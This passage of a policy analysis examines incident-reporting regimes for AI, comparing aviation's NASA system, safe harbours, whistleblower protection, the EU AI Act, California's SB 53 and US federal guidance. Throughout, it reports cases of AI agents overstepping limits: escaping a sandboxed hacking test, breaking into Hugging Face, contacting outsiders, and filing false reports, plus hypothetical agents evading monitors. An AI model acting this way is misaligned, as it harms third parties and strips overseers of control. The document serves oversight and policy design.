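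The table shows what would change its mind. All the figures are invented:

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Cost if discovered | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2m | 20% | $6m | $1.2m | Silence |
| Discovery becomes more likely | $2m | 40% | $6m | $2.4m | Reporting |
| Legal protection halves the cost of reporting | $1m | 20% | $6m | $1.2m | Reporting |
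| Protection also halves the cost for companies that hid an incident | $1m | 20% | $3m | $0.6m | Silence |

Doubling the chance of discovery makes reporting the better choice for a company, and so does halving what it loses by reporting. But leniency encourages reporting only if it is reserved for companies that come forward. If companies that hide incidents get the same leniency once outsiders find out, they again do better by staying silent.

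For incidents involving AI agents, the real chance of discovery may be well below 20%. In the 2026 cases, outsiders usually saw only a fragment of what had happened and couldn't trace it to a developer. If the chance were 2%, the expected cost of silence would be $120,000, and legal protection alone could hardly bring the cost of reporting below that. If reporting cost the company $2 million, discovery would have to cost it more than $100 million to make reporting the less expensive choice. This is a strong argument for making discovery more likely rather than relying only on legal protection or large fines. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is running it.

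A company can weigh the consequences of reporting an incident only if it knows the incident happened. It can avoid the decision by never reading its logs, and the more a report would hurt it, the less reason it has to look. Protection for those who report therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor. Some companies disclose incidents voluntarily, but a regime that relied on voluntary disclosure would get the fewest reports from the companies that most need oversight.

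### How aviation gets its reports

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

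The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded in 1975 by inviting people to report safety problems. It soon decided that NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, should receive the reports, because the FAA itself can fine pilots and suspend their licences. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. It handles a report as follows, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

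1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a form describing what happened.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the organisations that can fix it, without saying who reported it.
3. For reports that need more detail, an analyst may phone the reporter.
4. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved. It sends the top strip of the form, with the reporter's name and a time stamp, back to the reporter as a receipt.
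5. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

NASA runs the system that collects aviation safety reports, and the FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says that NASA has never had a breach of confidentiality in the system.

The receipt gives pilots a selfish reason to report. If the FAA learns about a violation from another source, it can still rule that the pilot broke the rules. But it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

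- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The form therefore works like insurance. A pilot gives up little more than the time to fill it in, and is protected if the FAA finds out about the incident some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the national accident investigation board, with the names still attached.

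ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 8,800 a month. NASA says in a newsletter that ASRS now generally gets more than 10,000 a month, although the same newsletter lists 8,846 for February 2026. ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976.

Most of these reports don't lead to anything by themselves. Fewer than 20% go into the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, and NASA has issued about one alert for every 280 reports. Experienced pilots and controllers still have to read them all, and the FAA helps pay for that work.

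The number of reports shows that people will report their own mistakes under these rules, but not how much safer flying became as a result. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented. It does say that ASRS contributed a good deal to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. The system has combined a neutral receiver, confidentiality and limited immunity from the start, so it is also hard to tell which of these brings in the reports.

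Reports about the most advanced AI would be harder to keep confidential than aviation reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. If one of them reported that its agents had broken into a site for sharing AI models, people could identify the company even with its name removed. The FAA's waiver is also valuable because pilots need their licences to work. A regulator could offer AI companies something comparable only if it had the power to fine them or suspend their activities.

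The aviation model is a much better fit for the organisations that use AI. Thousands of clinics might use the same AI scribe, so a doctor could report a false note without revealing which clinic it came from. A professional regulator could also promise not to discipline doctors for honest mistakes they report promptly.

### Safe harbours for AI companies

Frontier developers can't easily stay anonymous, so most proposals for them rely on a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who report promptly and candidly from some penalties or legal uses of the report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that companies could pay a deposit before joining a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. GovAI recommends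 piloting safe harbours.

The US government has sent mixed signals. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea of the government being a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October, the White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By mid-November, it was reportedly urging federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that came forward. That report comes from Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, so its details are less certain.

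These positions may be more compatible than they sound. An agency can give up its own fines for a company that reports an incident and still leave the company liable to the people it harmed. What a safe harbour costs victims depends on which protection the law gives:

| Protection for a company that reports | What a victim can still do |
|---|---|
| The regulator waives its own penalties | Sue, using any evidence |
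| Courts can't use the report | Sue, using logs, emails and witnesses |
| Courts can't use the report or anything found because of it | Sue, but with much less evidence |
| Nobody can sue over the incident | Nothing |

The objection that safe harbours deprive victims of evidence is strongest against a ban on using anything found because of the report, because a company could report an incident and then argue that its most damaging emails came to light only through the report. The FAA's promise covers information derived from reports, but it applies only to the FAA's own enforcement, not to a lawsuit by an injured passenger. For AI, it would be safer to protect only the report itself and let courts use records the company already had.

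Even then, victims can't sue over an incident they don't know about, and they wouldn't learn of it from a confidential report to a regulator. The law should therefore make telling the victims a condition of protection, with a short delay if the warning would expose a security hole.

The other objection is that a safe harbour shields negligence. A company might run a sloppy test, damage someone else's systems and avoid a fine by reporting it. The Institute for Security and Technology wants liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as a backstop for a regime's other rules. The risk of shielding negligence is a good reason to exclude severe harm from protection, as aviation excludes accidents, and to exclude deliberate and reckless conduct. It is a weaker reason to deny protection for near misses, which may have no victim and which the regulator might otherwise never hear about.

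Aviation's five-year limit on repeat offenders wouldn't work well for AI developers. A pilot may go a whole career without a serious violation, but a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will probably have another incident within five years. A better rule would withdraw protection when a company repeats a failure it had promised to fix.

It is also uncertain how many extra reports a safe harbour would bring in. OpenAI and Anthropic published several incidents without one, so it would partly protect companies that would have reported anyway. A trial could help settle this if the regulator compared the number and candour of reports before and after. A twelve-month trial may be too short, because Anthropic's January intrusion went unnoticed for at least six months.

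### Protecting employees who speak up

With a safe harbour, a company risks less by reporting. Whistleblower protection shields employees who reveal wrongdoing or danger, so a company that stays silent is more likely to be found out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower protection as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose.

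A small change in employees' willingness to speak can have a large effect. Suppose ten employees know about an incident and each independently has a 2.2% chance of telling a regulator. The chance that at least one does is about 20%. If protection raised each employee's chance to 5%, the combined chance would be about 40%, which in the earlier example was enough to make the company report the incident itself. The protection could therefore work even if hardly anyone used it.

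Employees who report incidents without protection could lose their jobs, their shares in the company and their chances of working for one of its few competitors. Few engineers would give up their equity, as Jacob Coxon did, to report one badly run test.

Whistleblower protection has to cover reports of dangers as well as illegal acts. According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A law that protected only employees who reveal illegal acts might therefore not have protected an OpenAI engineer who told the state about it. A better rule would protect anyone who reports what they reasonably believe is a serious danger, even if they turn out to be wrong.

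Some of those people will be wrong, and investigating their claims will take up the regulator's and the company's time. Others may reveal trade secrets or security holes. Requiring them to go first to a regulator with technical staff and a secure channel would limit the damage, as long as they could go further if the regulator ignored them.

Companies might also respond by telling fewer employees about incidents. That would leave fewer potential whistleblowers, but also fewer people able to recognise the same failure if it happened again. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) leaves whistleblowing out of its scope. Whistleblowing does need different rules from company reporting, because it doesn't depend on the company's cooperation. But a regulator needs both, because when a company reports nothing, the regulator can't tell whether nothing has gone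 wrong or nobody dares to say so.

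## What current laws and official guidance require

OpenAI told European Union regulators that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to GovAI, officials in California, OpenAI's home state, said the same breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. The rules differ mainly in which harms count. California usually requires developers to report an event only if it kills or injures someone, while the EU's rules for the largest models also cover serious cyberattacks.

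The breach is also a good test for other rules because its facts are well known. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, 2026, and took credentials and private code, but hurt nobody. OpenAI realised on July 20 that its agents were responsible, so a deadline counted from discovery would have run from that day.

### The EU duty for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. The one in Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe. The company that develops such a system, or sells it under its own name, must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*,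 2025).

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which companies have criticised. The European Commission tried to fill the gaps with draft guidance in September 2025. The draft's criteria for property damage include how significant the property is and whether the damage is permanent, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

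The deadline depends on the harm. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide for software developers, sets out the three limits, which in the Act's own terms are:

- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement" that harms people in several member states
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident

These are the latest dates allowed. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

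If a recruitment program starts rejecting applicants with foreign names on March 1 and an employer notices on June 1, the employer must tell the provider immediately, and the provider has until June 16 to tell the authority. The three months in which nobody noticed don't count against either of them.

Many ordinary AI failures fall outside Article 73 of the EU AI Act. An AI scribe that only drafts a doctor's notes is probably not a high-risk system, so its maker wouldn't have to report that it invented a line about psychedelic mushrooms in a patient's notes. If the AI is itself a medical device, separate EU rules already cover the reporting of injuries, and Article 73 adds only a duty to report violations of fundamental rights.

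The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the date Article 73 would start to apply. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and Council provisionally agreed on new start dates of December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it would have little practical effect before those dates.

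It would not have covered the Hugging Face breach in any case, because OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, which is not one of the high-risk uses.

### The EU duty for the largest general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is in this group, which includes the leading models of every frontier developer. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission has published a template for these reports and that filing one is not an admission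 of wrongdoing.

"Undue delay" is not a number, but the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models supplies some. Companies that sign the Code agree to send a first report within these limits, counted from when they learn that their model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
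| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

While the incident continues, the company updates its report at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

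The five-day category fits the Hugging Face breach best. The agents caused no deaths and no irreversible damage to critical infrastructure, and lawyers could dispute whether copying private code is "serious harm to property". Counting from July 20, OpenAI had until July 25 to report. It told the public on July 21, so the deadline wouldn't have made it disclose the breach sooner.

The Commission also had little power to punish a late report at the time. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. Fines can now reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

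### Whether the EU would hear about the next breach

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The wording of the rules makes this plausible.

Under the EU AI Act, an incident counts as serious only if it leads to harm. OpenAI's agents reached the public internet on July 8, three days before they got into Hugging Face's production systems. If OpenAI had stopped them on July 9, before they harmed anybody, it would probably not have had to report anything. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) names early warning as the first aim of the duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems, which uses the same definition. But when reports are required only after serious harm, they come too late for the first victim and can at best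 help warn others.

Another gap is that the clearest category for a cyberattack appears in the Code, not in the Act's own list of harms. A company that hadn't signed the Code could say that its agents had stolen some data but had not seriously harmed anyone's property, so it had no duty to report to the AI Office. The Commission might reply that stealing personal data violates fundamental rights. That argument would work if the agents took customer records, but it would be weak if they took only source code.

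The third problem is that Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers tests like OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The argument is strongest for a model that the company never intends to release, like the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

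There are good reasons to doubt that the exemption applies. It ends when a model goes on the market, so it gives little cover to a company testing a model it already sells. Article 55 also requires providers to assess systemic risks that come from a model's development, which would make little sense if the Act didn't cover anything before release. And the exemption doesn't extend to testing "in real-world conditions". OpenAI could answer that it had planned a sealed test and that its agents got out by accident, but it would then be claiming an exemption for laboratory work on the grounds that its containment had failed.

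The replies to the exemption argument seem stronger when the company already sells the model or plans to. The exemption could well apply to a model used only for research, and companies tend to test their most capable systems internally first. An EU court may have to decide whether it applies.

The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from December 4. The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models.

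### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds:

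1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to draw out such behaviour.

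If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

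The Hugging Face breach clearly does not meet any of the first three tests. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights, nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The breach was a loss of control in the everyday sense, but California requires one to be reported only when somebody dies or is injured.

The fourth kind is harder to rule out. ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, measures hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this materially increased catastrophic risk. Getting past a weak barrier is not the same as deceiving the people who built it. On risk, an official could reasonably have argued that the increase was material, because the agents broke into a real company and coordinated with one another, or that it wasn't, because OpenAI could still have ended the episode by switching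 off its own machines.

If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report it. Under SB 53, a "large" developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. The state's attorney general has to seek the penalty in court. Smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no penalty for them if they don't.

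The Office of Emergency Services also takes reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public. Reports are exempt from California's public records law. This should make companies more candid, but it also means outsiders can't check whether the state acted on the reports. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. Even a guidance document can qualify. If the federal government creates a good reporting process, California could let companies use it so they don't have to report twice.

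### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition of a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act adopts the term "critical safety incident" and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The main difference in New York's law is that a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, a fifth of the time California allows. Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

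New York's law was not in force in July 2026. If it had been, its shorter deadline would have required OpenAI to report the breach by July 23, but only if the breach counted as a critical safety incident. New York's definition closely follows California's, so the breach would probably not have met it either.

### Federal laws that catch some AI incidents

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models, but Merken and Scarcella describe several older laws that cover some of its consequences. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, though the rules vary. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety, for instance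 by hiding a known security weakness.

These laws mostly require the organisation whose systems or data were breached to report it. In July that was Hugging Face, a private company that the four-day rule doesn't cover. It would have had to notify people only if the agents had taken the kinds of personal information that state laws protect. None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face whose agents had attacked it, although OpenAI did so on the day it found out.

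A 2022 federal law known as CIRCIA creates a broader duty to report cyberattacks. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty can't begin until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues its final rule, which was still waiting for White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Meanwhile, CISA has expanded its existing incident reporting form to collect more detail on attackers' techniques.

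*Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reported in mid-November that the White House task force had discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks, and that even the law behind voluntary sharing of cyber threat information was due to expire in December.

### The federal guidance on control incidents

On October 16, 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the closest thing the United States has to a national standard for incidents like OpenAI's. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with limited supervision. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI, including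 models that already exist. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where companies test AI models.

The document defines a "super intelligence control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator set on the task or on human oversight. The event doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company or involve hacking. Unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and misuse of physical machinery can all qualify.

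"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the guidance doesn't treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The use of Grok to make sexualised images would not count as a control incident either, because Grok did what its users asked. The definition therefore excludes much of the misuse recorded in the AI Incident Database.

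The Hugging Face breach clearly fits the definition, because nobody told the agents to leave their sandbox or attack another company. The warning sign in late May, when an agent messaged other agents and went online without permission, may also fit. Nobody had instructed the agent to do this, and it broke the operator's limits, so the only doubt is whether the behaviour was "significant". If it wasn't, it could still have been a "control near-miss", which the guidance defines as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. A company following the guidance could therefore have had something to report about six weeks before the breach.

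The agencies have not described control incidents consistently. In a press release about the guidance, the NSA (2026) describes them as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The May episode might not count under that wording, because it had no known effect outside OpenAI. The definition in the guidance is safer to follow. It is also more useful, because it can cover a failure before anyone gets hurt.

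Three of the ten practices concern reporting. Companies should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer explains that they can send information about both incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. The guidance also asks companies to set criteria and severity scores for incidents in advance, and to open a channel for outsiders to report problems. Such a channel might have helped Hugging Face in the week when it knew an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, though Hugging Face would have had to guess which developer to contact.

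Companies that use the government channel have to trust the people who receive their reports. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the NIST centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. A company might hesitate to send technical experts a candid account of its failures if it expected political staff to read it too.

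### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, has spoken much more firmly than the agencies. On October 9, the day Anthropic disclosed its agents' visa applications and false murder tip, the task force said developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and quickly remedy any harm. Its leaders then warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", as Stan reports.

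At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, to design the reporting process. The process is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. That covers more than the agencies' guidance, which doesn't count behaviour that an attacker directs, as in a jailbreak, where a person gets a model to break its rules. Unless somebody aligns the two definitions, a developer may have to report to the government under both.

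The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for the task force to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks, with "model control and accountability" as one of the study's three subjects. According to Stan, participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

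The demand for immediate disclosure therefore has little basis in law. It builds on an accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September, which President Trump has called "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that, when the administration announced the accord, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A company that waits a month to report could anger the White House and lose government business, but it wouldn't break a federal law on AI incidents.

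On December 3 the accord's signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to deadlines for four of its central goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors could find incidents that a company missed or chose not to disclose, but the accord remains nonbinding.

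A requirement to report "immediately" must also specify when the reporting period begins. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it in its logs, which is slow if the period begins at discovery. If the period begins when the model acts, a developer can comply only if it monitors its agents as they work.

A bill in Congress, described by Merken and Scarcella, would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Unlike California's law, it would cover warning signs as well as injuries, so it might have covered what OpenAI's agents did in May. A separate Senate proposal would impose a "duty of care" on developers and let the commerce secretary demand evidence of their precautions. That could uncover weak monitoring, but it would not require developers to report each failure. Any bill that doesn't pass before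 the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced.

### The United Kingdom and Japan

The UK has no general law requiring frontier developers to report AI incidents. Its AI Security Institute works with developers by agreement and can't compel them to report. When the institute's own test agents contacted real people in July, it published an account, though no AI law required it to.

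Other British laws cover some of the consequences. An organisation responsible for personal data must report a breach to the Information Commissioner within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Hugging Face might have had to report under this rule if the agents had taken British users' personal data. The fact that OpenAI's agents were the intruders would not by itself have required OpenAI to report under it. Makers of medical devices, including devices that use AI, must report serious incidents to the health products regulator.

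Japan also relies on cooperation. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, but it imposes no fines and no general duty to report incidents. Japan's AI Safety Institute has issued guidance on responding to AI incidents for policymakers, executives and security teams. The institute says the guidance is meant to explain why organisations need to prepare and what they should consider, not to list best practices. A company that suffers a serious leak of personal data must report it, usually within three to five days. As in Britain, that duty falls on whoever held the data.

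### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | Deadline | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Providers of the largest general-purpose models report serious incidents | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | Covered, according to Bastians and Herbosch; OpenAI notified the AI Office |
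| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if life is in imminent danger | Below the threshold, according to state officials |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Not yet in force; probably below the threshold |
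| US securities rules | Public companies disclose material cybersecurity incidents | Investors | 4 business days | Hugging Face not covered, as a private company |
| US federal guidance | Organisations training or testing agents share control incidents and near misses | NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Fits the definition, but came three months later |
| White House demand | AI developers disclose incidents involving their models | Federal officials, through a process still in design | "Immediately", with no law behind it | Would fit, but came three months later |
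| UK data protection law | Organisations responsible for personal data report breaches | Information Commissioner | 72 hours | Only if the agents took British users' data; the duty would be Hugging Face's |
| Japanese data protection law | Organisations holding personal data report serious leaks | Personal Information Protection Commission | Usually 3 to 5 days | Only if the agents took Japanese users' data; the duty would be Hugging Face's |

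## Deciding what must be reported, how fast and on what form

Reporting laws differ because lawmakers have made different choices about which events count, who must report them and how fast. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, draws on nine American industries and sets out seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. The table applies their list to NASA's aviation system and to California's SB 53.

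| Choice | NASA's aviation system | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Pilots, controllers and others, to NASA | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety, plus theft of model weights |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory |
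| Reporter's identity | NASA knows it, then removes it | The state knows it but doesn't publish it |
| What happens next | Alerts and a public database | An annual summary, from 2027 |

A government should choose the goal of its reporting system first because the goal limits the other choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, since people are reluctant to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. A government that wants both will probably need at least two reporting channels.

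### Near misses

The simplest reporting duty covers only events that did harm. A company can often tell whether somebody was hurt, and serious injuries are rare enough for a small office to read every report. But such a duty leaves out most of the cases a regulator could learn from. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event, though nobody knows the ratio for AI.

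GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses, and so does CSET, the Georgetown research centre, in a 2025 brief on what incident reports should contain. Unlike the OECD, CSET separates near misses from hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event. Under its proposal, a company would have to report that a driverless car ran a stop sign at an empty junction, but could choose whether to report a software fault that might cause a car to do this.

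Mandatory near-miss reporting would be stricter than normal practice elsewhere. Wei and Heim found that near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary, and that researchers agree regulators shouldn't punish companies or people for reporting their own near misses. Regulators could require reporting and still follow that advice by penalising only companies that fail to report.

The phrase "could have caused harm" is vague, and companies take advantage of vague rules. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers, when it was unclear which safety documents they had to hand over, denied that defects existed and sent the regulator confusing answers. One of them later recalled cars for the same problems the regulator had raised. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer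 complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

A short list of observable events would leave less room for argument. For AI agents, it might include these:

- An agent reaches a network that its operator meant to keep it off.
- An agent uses credentials that nobody gave it.
- An agent enters an outsider's system, or contacts outsiders, without permission.
- An agent disables or evades the tools that monitor it.
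- A model's weights leave the developer's control.

Under this list, OpenAI would have had to report the unauthorised internet access that its staff saw in late May 2026. Gomez and colleagues cite a precedent in public health. World Health Organization rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people fall ill.

A list covers only failures that somebody has thought of, so the regulator would have to update it regularly and keep a general requirement to report serious harm, whatever its cause.

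### Training, testing and internal use

GovAI also wants the duty to cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Nearly all the agent incidents disclosed in 2026 happened in tests, so a duty that began only when a model went on sale would have missed most of them. Such incidents can still harm outsiders, as when a model that was never meant for release did most of the damage to Hugging Face's servers.

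The objection to requiring a report of every instance of bad behaviour in testing is that testers provoke it on purpose. Such a duty would discourage testing and send the regulator thousands of reports about experiments that worked as planned.

A sensible rule would require a report when an event went beyond the limits of the test. An agent that hacks a dummy server in a sealed sandbox has done the task it was given, and nobody outside needs to know. OpenAI would have had to report that its agents reached the public internet on July 8, because they broke a barrier that was supposed to hold. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, but it would still have had to report that they sent harmful files to real people. Failed escape attempts inside a secure test could go into a periodic summary.

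The same rule works for a company's own use of its models. If an internal coding agent deletes an employee's files by mistake, that is mostly the company's business, but if it switches off a monitoring system first, customers who will soon use the same model have an interest in knowing.

### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting because each has gaps when used alone. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents, mandatory reporting misses whatever the law leaves out, and citizens can report only what they can see. CSET's follow-up brief adds that companies should use the same full form for mandatory and voluntary reports, with the fields optional in voluntary ones, while citizens should get a shorter form.

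| Channel | Who would use it | What it would collect |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Developers and large deployers | Serious harm and listed near misses |
| Voluntary | Companies, their staff and outside researchers | Hazards and less serious near misses |
| Citizen | Patients, job applicants, journalists and watchdogs | Any harm that someone suspects AI caused |

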